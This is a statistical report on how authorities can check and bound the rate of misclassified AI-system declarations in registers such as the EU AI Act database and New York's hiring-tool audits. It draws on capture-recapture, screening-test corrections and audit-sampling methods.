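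The audits that employers did post may be a skewed sample too. Nearly all of them reported selection rates close enough across groups to pass the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. An employer with a worse result had good reason to keep it private, since a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. The city department responsible for enforcement had no power to look for breaches and relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints.

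EU authorities have stronger powers to ask questions, but when a provider has registered nothing, they also start without knowing whether it has any systems to ask about.

### Inventories of government AI

Public agencies' inventories also have gaps, even though the agencies have no product to sell. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded that 198 of 204 state agencies (97%) had answered its survey and that none had reported using a high-risk system. The next edition, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six in use. One was COMPAS, an assessment tool that the state's prisons had used for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so the first list was evidently incomplete despite the high response rate.

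The department attributes the longer list to more thorough review. However, the interviews it describes were with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six agencies withdrew their entries after reassessing them. Such interviews can remove systems that do not belong on the list, but they do little to find omissions among the roughly 165 agencies that answered and reported no high-risk systems.

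New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under a different law, Local Law 35. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies in the 2025 list, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. The increase could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting more of it. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit. He found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies were not reporting clearly and that there was still no consensus on what counts as AI. The city's technology office pointed to the record number of tools in its latest list, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

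At the federal level, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that listed AI uses. Some entries lacked required details, such as whether the use was still in planning, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI, so the 15 agencies did not necessarily leave uses out.

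Entries that don't belong on the list do less damage than omissions, because a checker can recognise them. But they waste checks and make the error rate look lower. If 300 of the 3,000 entries turned out not to be AI, the 60 errors would be 2.2% of the genuine declarations instead of 2%. Duplicates also need removing before the draw, since a system with two entries has roughly twice the chance of selection.

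### Estimating what is missing

The simplest way to find missing systems is to compare the register with records compiled for another purpose. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, did this for New York State, where 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported 19 AI programs. State contract records showed that the State Police and the homeland security department both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only the homeland security department had listed it. The motor vehicles department had left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. These omissions may have been permitted, because the state lets agencies ask to withhold entries for privacy or safety reasons.

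Every source of this kind has gaps. Procurement records cover public buyers, so they miss tools sold only to private firms. Job advertisements can reveal a tool if they warn applicants that software will screen them, or if a developer is recruiting engineers to build one. Complaints depend on people knowing that AI was involved, and rejected applicants often don't.

Matching identifies particular missing systems but doesn't show how many others are missing. Statisticians estimate that number with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists developed for counting animals. To count fish, for example, biologists mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

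Suppose the EU database contains 200 recruitment tools, counting both exempt and high-risk entries. Investigators who read job advertisements find 90 such tools, and 60 of those are in the database. The database therefore contains two thirds of the tools in the advertisements. If it also contains two thirds of all recruitment tools, the total is

200 × 90 / 60 = 300.

On this estimate, 100 tools are missing from the database. The investigators have found 30 of them, and the other 70 are on neither list.

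The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, so that a tool in the database is no more likely to appear in the advertisements than a tool outside it. This is probably false, because a large vendor tends to have both a compliance department and many customers who advertise. Suppose there are really 400 tools, half from well-known firms and half from obscure ones, and the lists are independent within each half.

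| | Tools that exist | In the database | In the advertisements | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known firms | 200 | 150 | 75 | 56 |
| Obscure firms | 200 | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 90 | 60 |

The investigators would see the same totals as before, 200, 90 and 60, and would estimate 300. That is 100 too low, though the usual 95% margin for chance is only about 35 either way. If they could sort the tools by type of firm, they could estimate each group separately and get much closer to 400. But the estimate for obscure firms would then depend on only four matches, and would be 250 with three matches or 150 with five.

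The estimate can instead be too high. If unregistered tools attract more complaints than registered ones, a list built from complaints will overlap too little with the database. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If staff missed 10 of the 60 matches because products were listed under different names, the estimate would rise from 300 to 360. The estimate still leaves out tools that could never appear on either list, such as one that a company builds for itself and never mentions.

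Some missing tools may fall outside Annex III, so a missing tool is not necessarily misclassified. The authority could check the 30 it has found. If 12 were high-risk, it might estimate that 40 of the 100 missing tools are high-risk, but only if the 30 resemble the 70 that nobody has found. It should publish this estimate separately from its upper confidence bound, which does not need that assumption.

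### Products, deployments or providers

An authority that compiles its own list has to decide whether to list products, deployments or providers. The EU register lists products, each with one responsible provider. That works for estimating a false omission rate but is much less useful for learning how customers use an exempt system. Among deployers, only those using high-risk systems file entries. Under a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, public bodies should do so and other deployers may do so voluntarily. The authority would normally have to ask the provider of an exempt system who uses it.

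A list of deployments could include the employer who buys a filing tool and uses it to rank applicants. But the list would be long and soon out of date, and many firms that belong on it would not know they had anything to report. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, which is partly why the student investigators could not tell who was covered.

Listing providers is the most promising way to reach products that nobody registered, because a company appears in a trade register whether or not it thinks its products fall under Annex III. The authority can draw companies at random and ask each about all its AI products. The appliedAI Institute's study of 628 German AI startups shows that such a list is feasible for at least one part of the market. Most companies in a general trade register would have no AI product, so the authority would probably start from a narrower list, such as the members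 of a software association, and accept that it would miss some providers.

If the authority draws companies at random, each with the same chance of selection, and checks one product at each, a product from a company with ten is a tenth as likely to be checked as a product from a company with one. The authority must then give it ten times the weight when estimating an error rate. Checking every product at each selected company avoids the weighting, but a company's classifications tend to be right or wrong together, so ten checks at one company provide less information than one check at each of ten companies.

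An authority can combine the approaches by sampling declarations from the register for its upper limit and keeping some staff time to check companies with no entry. The EU's general market surveillance law lets it demand information from those companies too. These checks will take longer, though, because a provider that never claimed the exemption may have no written assessment to hand over.

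## What a single check can establish

The upper bound of 15% for the small register of 20 declarations rests on the assumption that a check always reveals an error. In practice, checks miss some misclassified systems and cast doubt on some harmless ones. How often this happens depends partly on how much the authority examines beyond the provider's own account.

### Documents, interviews and tests

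Suppose a provider has registered a recruitment tool and says it only puts CVs into a uniform format. The easiest check is to read the provider's written assessment alongside its instructions and advertising. This can expose a legal mistake, such as claiming the exemption for a tool that profiles applicants, or a contradiction, such as a website advertising a ranked shortlist. But it will not reveal a ranking feature that the documents don't mention.

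Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *AIReg-Bench* that people who assess AI systems for compliance consider technical documentation the most important evidence. This documentation often lacks facts that bear on the risk class. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used software to look for 44 such facts in the documentation of their two systems, and it found no value for 38 in one case and 39 in the other. The files came from public code repositories, and an assessment that a provider writes for an authority should be more relevant. Some of the gaps were harmless, since all five experts still agreed on the class of the CV-ranking tool. But a single missing fact can prevent classification. appliedAI Institute could not classify a platform for analysing batteries from its public description, because the class depended on whether the platform performed a safety function.

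An accurate document can also mislead. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits published under New York City's Local Law 144. It found that the hiring tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once it accounted for applicants with missing race or sex data.

In a deeper check, inspectors can also interview recruiters about how they use the tool, and read usage logs, contracts and support requests. If the logs show that recruiters open only the first ten CVs on each list, the tool is probably doing more than formatting. Interviews and records are also the best evidence of whether a person properly reviews an output, which documents alone cannot prove. However, staff may describe the official procedure instead of what they do, and a provider may steer inspectors towards its most careful customers.

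The deepest check tests the system in use. Inspectors could submit pairs of CVs that differ in one qualification and see whether the order changes. This can reveal a function that the documents omit and users have not noticed. But it covers only the version and settings the inspectors try, and the provider may switch on ranking for other customers. A test also can't settle a legal question, such as whether a risk is "significant", so it does not replace reading the assessment.

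### Sensitivity and specificity

The *sensitivity* of a check is the probability that it flags a misclassified system. Its *specificity* is the probability that it clears a correct declaration. An authority needs to know both, because a check that clears every declaration has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero.

Sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors on the register. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 declarations are wrong, 40 through honest mistakes or doubtful readings and 20 deliberately. If a document check detects 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, it finds 32 + 4 = 36 errors, a sensitivity of 60%. Now suppose clearer guidance prevents 30 of the honest mistakes. The same check would find 8 + 4 = 12 of the remaining 30 errors, a sensitivity of 40%. An authority that still assumed 60% would estimate 20 wrong declarations when there were 30.

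### The audit of New York City's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues.

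The department's check had a sensitivity of 1 in 17, or 6%, only if all 17 issues were real breaches, the department's one case was among them, and the state auditors missed nothing. If only five were real, the figure would be 20%. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department declined to commit to investigating the potential violations fully, so the true number may never be known. One company can have several issues, so the count of 17 does not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

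Timko and Schmidt describe potential violations concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, but no one was judging whether a system had been put in the wrong class. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits, so they were unlikely to include employers that had decided the law did not cover them. That decision is the closest equivalent to a low-risk declaration.

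The comparison is still useful because two public bodies reviewed the same companies' audits and reached very different results. DLA Piper reports that the department had used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the city's technology office to judge potential violations. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department did not consistently ask that office to help decide whether tools fell under the law. An authority can therefore lose a lot of sensitivity through poor procedure, before it reaches the limits of what documents can reveal. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

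The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. This was a cleaner measurement of another part of the system, because the auditors had made up the complaints and so knew the right outcome in advance.

An authority can test its checkers by mixing declarations it knows to be wrong into their normal work. If they recognise 16 of 20, the best estimate of their sensitivity is 80%, but with so few cases the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 60%. Even that limit may be too high, because the test cases are errors that somebody has already recognised, and these may be easier to spot than the rest.

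### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose the authority runs a document check with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% on all 3,000 declarations. The check flags 36 of the 60 wrong declarations and 147 of the 2,940 correct ones.

| | Wrong declarations | Correct declarations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 147 | 183 |
| Cleared | 24 | 2,793 | 2,817 |
| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

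Four out of five flags are false alarms, although the check clears 95% of correct declarations. There are 49 correct declarations for every wrong one, so the 5% of correct declarations that are flagged outnumber the wrong ones the check catches. The check would flag 6.1% of all declarations, about three times the actual false omission rate of 2%.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for this in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. Call the true rate *r*, the flagged share *p*, the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*. The flagged share consists of true finds and false alarms:

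p = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives

r = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the figures above, r = (0.061 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.011 / 0.55 = 2%, which is correct. The result depends on the assumed sensitivity and specificity being correct, and a small error in the specificity can make it badly wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate when 6.1% are flagged |
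|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 95% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 94% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 97% | 5.4% |

The correction also magnifies the effect of chance. If the authority checked 300 declarations drawn at random and flagged 12 of them, the formula would give a rate of minus 1.8%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, treats a negative result as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. But the result may be due to chance, which alone would produce a negative rate in roughly one in six samples of this size.

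The authority can avoid most of this trouble by examining every flagged declaration more thoroughly before counting it as wrong. If this second check removes all the false alarms, the whole procedure has 100% specificity and the formula reduces to r = p / Se. The authority would confirm 36 errors, or 1.2% of the register, and divide by 0.60 to get 2%.

The same division applies to an upper confidence bound. With a sensitivity of 60%, to state that at most 5% of declarations are wrong, an authority has to show that its checks would confirm errors in at most 3%. If it has overestimated the sensitivity, the bound will be too low, so it should use a cautious figure such as the lower limit from the test cases. But if that limit and the upper limit on confirmed errors each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined bound could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Allowing each only 2.5% restores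 the overall 5%, but lowers the sensitivity limit calculated from 16 recognised cases out of 20 to about 56%.

### Checking many systems cheaply and some thoroughly

Confirming the flagged cases does not find the 24 wrong declarations that the document check cleared. To estimate how many wrong declarations were cleared, the authority also has to thoroughly examine a random sample of the cleared declarations. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling*. In the first phase, junior staff or software run a cheap check on many declarations. In the second, a random sample of them is checked thoroughly.

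Suppose the authority thoroughly examines all 183 flagged declarations and a random sample of 300 from the 2,817 it cleared, and that a thorough check is always right. It confirms 36 errors in the first group. If it finds three in the second, it can estimate that about 28 of the cleared declarations are wrong (3/300 × 2,817). That makes about 64 errors in total, or 2.1% of the register. The authority can also estimate the sensitivity of its document check as 36/64, or 56%.

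That estimate depends heavily on the few errors found among the 300. With one error the total would be 45, and with five it would be 83. The authority could instead have skipped the document checks and thoroughly examined 483 declarations drawn at random from the whole register. The typical sampling error would then be about 18 wrong declarations instead of 14, so the two-phase design improves the estimate only modestly and requires 3,000 document checks. But the authority would expect to find about 39 misclassified systems with two phases, compared with 10 in the simple random sample.

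The thorough checkers should not know whether the first check flagged or cleared a declaration. If they start from the first result, they are likely to repeat some of its mistakes, and the first check will seem more accurate than it is.

### How tax researchers estimate what examiners miss

Two-phase sampling requires a thorough check that the authority can trust, and tax offices don't have one even for their most detailed audits. They have tried other ways to estimate the unreported income that audits miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) once compared its audit findings with documents on which third parties, such as employers, report income. Of the unreported income shown on those documents, examiners had missed $2.28 for every dollar they had detected. The IRS therefore began multiplying the unreported income that examiners detected without such documents, typically by 3.28. This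 assumed that examiners miss the same proportion of income when no third party has reported it.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, instead used differences between examiners. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one consistently finds twice as much evasion, the other is probably missing some. Feinstein's model has one equation for how much a taxpayer evades, based on characteristics such as income and occupation, and another for the fraction an examiner detects. The second includes a separate effect for each examiner with at least 15 cases in the sample. Feinstein called such models *detection controlled*.

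Feinstein estimated that the average examiner in IRS audits from 1982 and 1985 detected about half of all evasion, so total evasion was about 1.95 times what the audits found. He warned against relying too much on the absolute detection rates. It is hard to tell from audit results alone whether people evade little and examiners find most of it, or people evade a lot and examiners find a smaller share of it. Feinstein's model assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none.

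The IRS still uses a version of this method, which raises audit results to what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment increased the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The adjusted figure is too low if even the best examiners miss some kinds of evasion, and may be too high if examiners find problems that aren't real. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the research audits separately reviewed the same returns and generally identified different potential problems. The "best" examiner in one group may therefore miss much of what the other group would notice.

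The method would work poorly on a register with few errors. GAO estimates that about 65% of taxpayers with income from their own unincorporated business underreported it, so an examiner with 15 such cases would see about ten errors on average. If 2% of declarations are wrong, a checker with 15 cases would see 0.3. The authority would need to assign each checker 500 declarations to bring that average up to ten, and six checkers would then cover the entire register.

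GAO notes that the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice to test its estimates. An authority that can have two people independently check the same declarations can use the capture-recapture calculation again. Suppose one checker finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, of which the two together have found 36. The estimate is probably too low, because deliberate errors are likely to be hard for both checkers to spot.

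### When competent assessors disagree

These corrections all assume that the question being checked has a right answer. Marino and colleagues had three legal experts score each of 120 invented extracts of technical documentation for compliance with an article of the AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.651 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One extract about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the variation came from two experts who leaned in opposite directions, and without them alpha rose to 0.786.

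The experts judged compliance, not risk class, and some were law students, so an authority's trained staff might agree more often. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act's classification criteria are often abstract too, and leave the provider or deployer to evaluate the concrete risk. Two assessors with the same facts can therefore evaluate them differently.

When errors are rare, assessors can have a high overall rate of agreement even if they rarely agree on which declarations are wrong. Two assessors who each picked 2% of declarations at random and called them wrong would agree on about 96% of the register. An authority should therefore report how often its assessors agree about the declarations that at least one of them considers wrong.

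In the earlier example, the false omission rate was 2% on a lenient reading and 3.5% on a strict one because 45 declarations were contested. Suppose interviews and tests do not resolve them. If a strict assessor and a lenient one each check a random half of the register, the authority will find a rate of about 2.75%, which matches neither reading. Checking all 3,000 declarations would remove the sampling error but not the disagreement. However many checks it made, the authority could not state that at most 3% are wrong until a court or clearer guidance settled enough of the 45.

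## How many random checks bound the rate

The figures below leave out contested declarations. They assume that every other declaration is plainly right or wrong, that a check always shows which, and that the authority is equally likely to draw any of them. They also assume that the authority fixes the number of checks before it starts, because stopping as soon as the results look good would invalidate the figures. Under these assumptions, the number of checks it needs follows from basic probability.

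### When no check finds an error

Take a register so long that removing a few hundred entries barely changes what is left. If a share *p* of its declarations are wrong, one random check picks a correct declaration with probability 1 − p, and *n* checks all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. An authority that accepts a 5% risk of a misleadingly clean sample can rule out an error rate of p or more once

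(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors is 5.004% after 298 random checks and 4.95% after 299. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 checks with no errors. Ruling out a 5% rate takes only 59.

For small p, n is roughly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So n clean checks give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can say only that the risk is below about 3%. Halving the bound requires twice as many checks.

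### Why a longer register hardly needs more checks

On a real register, every clean check removes one correct declaration, so the next check is slightly more likely to hit an error. The *hypergeometric distribution* describes draws of this kind, and it is what produced the percentages for the register of 20. If *D* of *N* declarations are wrong, the chance that n checks miss them all is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

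If 30 of 3,000 declarations are wrong, the chance of finding no errors is 5.04% after 283 random checks and 4.98% after 284. So after 284 clean checks, the authority can say with 95% confidence that at most 29 declarations are wrong, just under 1%. To say that at most 5% are wrong, it has to rule out 151 or more errors, which takes 58 clean checks.

| Declarations on the register | Errors ruled out (1% of the register) | Clean checks needed |
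|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 or more | 189 |
| 1,000 | 10 or more | 258 |
| 3,000 | 30 or more | 284 |
| 30,000 | 300 or more | 297 |
| Unlimited | a rate of 1% or more | 299 |

A register of 30,000 declarations needs 297 checks, only 13 more than a register of 3,000. The first check has a 1% chance of finding an error whether 30 of 3,000 declarations are wrong or 300 of 30,000. The register's size matters only because each check removes an entry from those left to draw, and removing 297 of 30,000 barely changes the odds for the next check.

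This helps an authority that does not know how long its list is. A national authority, for instance, cannot filter the EU register for systems on sale in its own country. The European report *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* advises animal-health officials in that position to assume an infinite population. In its example, that assumption raises the number of samples from 313 to 332.

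On a short list, a sample large enough to support a tight bound can be most of the list. For example, US agencies declared 110 AI uses not high-impact after first presuming that they were. If six of those declarations were wrong, 43 random checks would miss all six 4.7% of the time, and 42 checks would miss them 5.1% of the time. So 43 clean checks rule out six or more errors with 95% confidence, but five could remain, which is 4.5% of the list. Ruling out two or more errors takes 86 clean checks, so a reviewer might as well check all 110.

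Sampling cannot show that a register has no errors unless it covers nearly every entry. To rule out a single wrong declaration among 3,000 at the same 5% risk, the authority would have to check 2,850. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, likewise warns inspectors that sampling can show that pest infestation is below a stated level, but not that pests are absent.

### The formula nuclear inspectors use

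The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states have diverted nuclear material that they declared. Its inspectors work from a list of containers and ask whether enough of them are short to add up to a dangerous amount. A state that wants to avoid detection would empty a few containers completely instead of skimming a little from many, so the inspectors plan for the smallest number of empty ones that would yield that amount. Call that number D. The basic formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary is

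n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up, where β is the accepted risk of missing every defect.

A sample of n out of N misses any particular error with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all D errors with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is approximate because a sample that has missed one error is slightly more likely to contain the next.

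In a technical manual, the IAEA (1982) gives a closer approximation:

n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1).

| | Basic formula | Closer formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 declarations, ruling out 30 errors | 286 | 284 | 284 |
| 110 declarations, ruling out 6 errors | 44 | 43 | 43 |

When the basic formula is off, it gives a sample that is slightly too large. Krieger and Burr, two IAEA statisticians, showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

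The IAEA often accepts a far higher risk than 5%. Its usual "low", "medium" and "high" levels aim for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. On the register of 3,000 with 30 errors, these would require 23, 69 and 222 checks under the basic formula. A 20% chance of detection may be enough to worry someone planning a diversion, but it cannot support a published upper limit on the error rate.

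### When the checks find errors

If 2% of the declarations on a register of 3,000 are wrong (60 errors), a random sample of 284 will contain no errors only about once in 400 samples. On average, the authority would find five or six.

Suppose the authority finds six errors in its sample of 284. Its best single estimate of the false omission rate is 6/284, or 2.1%. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which a sample of this size would contain six or fewer errors only 5% of the time. At a true rate of 3%, this would happen quite often, so the authority cannot rule out 3%. The chance falls to 5% when the rate is about 4.1%, so that is the bound. Statisticians call this the *Clopper–Pearson* method. With zero errors, it reduces to the formula for clean samples.

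Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default. Its upper end here is about 4.5%, because it allows only a 2.5% risk on that side. Either figure is defensible if the authority chooses its method before seeing the results.

The Clopper–Pearson calculation assumes the register is infinite. For a finite list, *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021) sets out the general approach of testing every possible number of errors and keeping those consistent with the sample. Applied in its one-sided form to six errors in 284 checks, this gives an upper bound of about 120 wrong declarations, or 4.0% of the 3,000.

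Auditors look such bounds up in printed tables. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one from the audit sampling guide of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. For a sample of 300, it gives these upper limits:

| Errors found in 300 checks | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 4.0% |

Each further error raises the limit by about half a percentage point. An authority that finds one error in 300 checks therefore cannot state a limit of 1%, even though its best estimate of the error rate is only 0.3%.

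### Passing a bad register and failing a good one

The calculations so far limit the chance of passing a register that doesn't meet the standard, but not the chance of failing one that does. If an authority plans to check 58 of the 3,000 declarations and tolerates no errors, it has less than a 5% chance of passing a register on which more than 5% of declarations are wrong. But it would fail a register with a true error rate of 2%, well within the 5% limit, 69% of the time.

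To lower that risk, the authority has to check more declarations and allow a few errors. All the plans below keep the chance of passing a register with 151 or more errors at 5% or less.

| Checks | Errors allowed | Chance of failing a register with 60 errors (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 69% |
| 122 | 2 | 44% |
| 302 | 9 | 7% |

The smallest sample that can support the 5% claim is 58. An authority that expects a rate near 2% needs about 300 checks to be fairly sure it can make the claim. The extra checks also give it a much better estimate of the rate.

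Manufacturers faced this problem a century ago. A buyer who receives a batch of components has to accept or reject it after testing only a few. The buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch is called the *consumer's risk*, and the seller's risk of having a good batch rejected is called the *producer's risk*. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) showed how to limit the consumer's risk with as little inspection as possible. Their later tables, published as *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), cut the cost of inspection across the Bell telephone system.

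ISO 2859, the international standard for this work, has separate plans for different supply arrangements. Part 1 suits a continuing series of batches (ISO, 1985). Its switching rules have the buyer inspect more strictly after poor batches and more lightly after good ones. Part 2 is for a single batch and starts from a "limiting quality", a defect rate the buyer wants to be nearly sure of rejecting. BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* puts the consumer's risk at that rate usually below 10%. A register that an authority examines for the first time is not part of a series, so part 2 is the closer model. A plan from part 1 would lose much of its protection, because there would be no next batch to inspect more strictly.

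ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, treats undue confidence as the auditor's main concern because it can lead to a wrong opinion on the accounts. According to the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the opposite mistake, too little confidence, usually just leads to extra work. That is less true for a market authority. If the authority announced that it could not confirm the 5% limit, legislators might tighten an exemption that most providers were using correctly.

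Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objected to fixing the two risks without regard to batch size. With those risks fixed, a register of 30,000 requires only 13 more checks than one of 3,000, but a misleadingly clean sample from the larger one would hide ten times as many misclassified systems. An authority with a larger register therefore has reason to accept a smaller risk, and so to check more declarations than the table of register sizes suggests.

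### Checks that miss errors

If checks have a sensitivity of 60% and the error rate is p, a random check finds an error with probability 0.6 × p, so the rule of three becomes n ≈ 3/(0.6 × p). On the register of 3,000, ruling out 30 errors then takes about 475 clean checks instead of 284.

On a short list, low sensitivity can make a target impossible to meet. Among the 110 American declarations, ruling out six errors takes 72 clean checks at 60% sensitivity, up from 43 at perfect sensitivity. If three declarations were wrong and reviewers checked all 110, they would still miss all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so ruling out three errors at the 5% level requires a more sensitive check.

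Veterinary scientists have the same trouble with imperfect blood tests. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that also allows for false alarms. It gives the number of animals to test and the maximum number that can test positive for the vet to still say that the disease is rarer than a stated level. An authority could use the method if it had no time to confirm its flagged cases, but it would need a trustworthy figure for specificity.

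### Errors that come in groups

A random sample of individual declarations remains valid when errors share a cause, such as a faulty template. Each of the 3,000 declarations still has the same chance of selection, and the hypergeometric formula holds however the errors arose.

If the authority draws providers and checks everything each has declared, it needs a larger sample when errors are clustered in a few providers. Drawing providers is tempting because one letter yields several files. Suppose 300 providers have ten declarations each, and all 30 errors belong to three of them. The authority has to draw enough providers to be likely to catch one of those three. According to the table of register sizes, that takes 189 providers, or 1,890 declarations, instead of the 284 needed when declarations are drawn individually.

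Real registers will be less extreme. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouped selection increases the variance of an estimate. When the authority checks *m* declarations at each provider, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ ("rho") is 0 if declarations from the same provider are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a provider always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. With ten declarations per provider and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 299 checks for a very large register would become about 840. This is a rule of thumb when errors are rare, and nobody knows ρ for low-risk declarations yet, so the safer choice is to draw declarations singly. Plant inspectors cannot always do that, since insects gather in one corner of a shipment, and *ISPM No. 31 Methodologies for sampling of consignments* has a separate set of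 formulas for them.

Grouped errors can also help the authority find others. ISA 530 suggests that auditors who notice a common feature among errors may look for every item that shares it. If two of the six errors came from the same template, the authority could search for other declarations based on it and correct them all. It would still count both errors in its estimate and keep the cases found by the search out of the random sample.

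### Why auditors check so few items

Financial auditors use the same mathematics when they test a company's internal controls, for instance by checking whether a manager approved each payment. They call it *attribute sampling*, because each item either has the required attribute or lacks it. The auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, an expected deviation rate and a confidence level. When the plan assumes no deviations and a single one triggers a closer look, auditors call it *discovery sampling*.

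Auditors use small samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large international firms. Most plan for zero deviations, a tolerable rate of 5% to 10% and a confidence level of 90% to 95%, which gives samples of 22 to 59 items. The US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG, 2011) gives its auditors similar settings.

These numbers are consistent with the formulas. The 59 comes from tolerating a 5% rate of wrong declarations at 95% confidence, and the 22 comes from tolerating 10% at 90% confidence. After 22 clean checks on the register of 3,000, there could still be up to 380 wrong declarations at 95% confidence.

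Auditors can accept that because the sample is only part of their evidence. Under ISA 530, the more they rely on other procedures that address the same question, the smaller the sample can be. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that, when testing amounts in the accounts, it would accept a confidence level of 30% if the risks were low and its other analysis was effective. At 30% confidence, four clean checks are enough to rule out an error rate of 10%. A failed control also doesn't always lead to an error, because a payment that nobody approved may still be correct. A misclassified system is itself the error an authority is looking for, and an authority opening its first register has little other evidence.

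Some audit samples can't be used to bound the rate at all. ISA 530 permits "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias, but rules it out for statistical sampling. Nobody knows each item's chance of being selected this way, so no formula can turn the results into a bound. Five of the six firms still allow haphazard selection when testing controls, and only one of those five requires a larger sample when it is used.

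Auditors are stricter than many researchers about missing evidence, and an authority should follow their example. If the papers for a selected item are lost and no suitable alternative procedure exists, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as a deviation. Suppose ten of 284 providers never send their assessments and the other 274 declarations are correct. Dropping the ten would leave the upper bound at about 1%. Counting them as errors raises it to nearly 6%, which is the figure to use if a missing assessment could mean a wrong declaration. Replacing a selected entry is acceptable only if the check does not apply to it, for instance because it is not an AI system.

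An authority could also combine its sample with what it already believes, doing explicitly what auditors do by judgment. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for this when a sample contains no events, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". In the simplest version, the authority treats its prior knowledge as equivalent to a number of clean checks. Knowledge equivalent to 100 clean checks would reduce the number needed for a very large register from 299 to 199. ISO (2022) has two-stage plans for auditors that make similar use of earlier inspection results.

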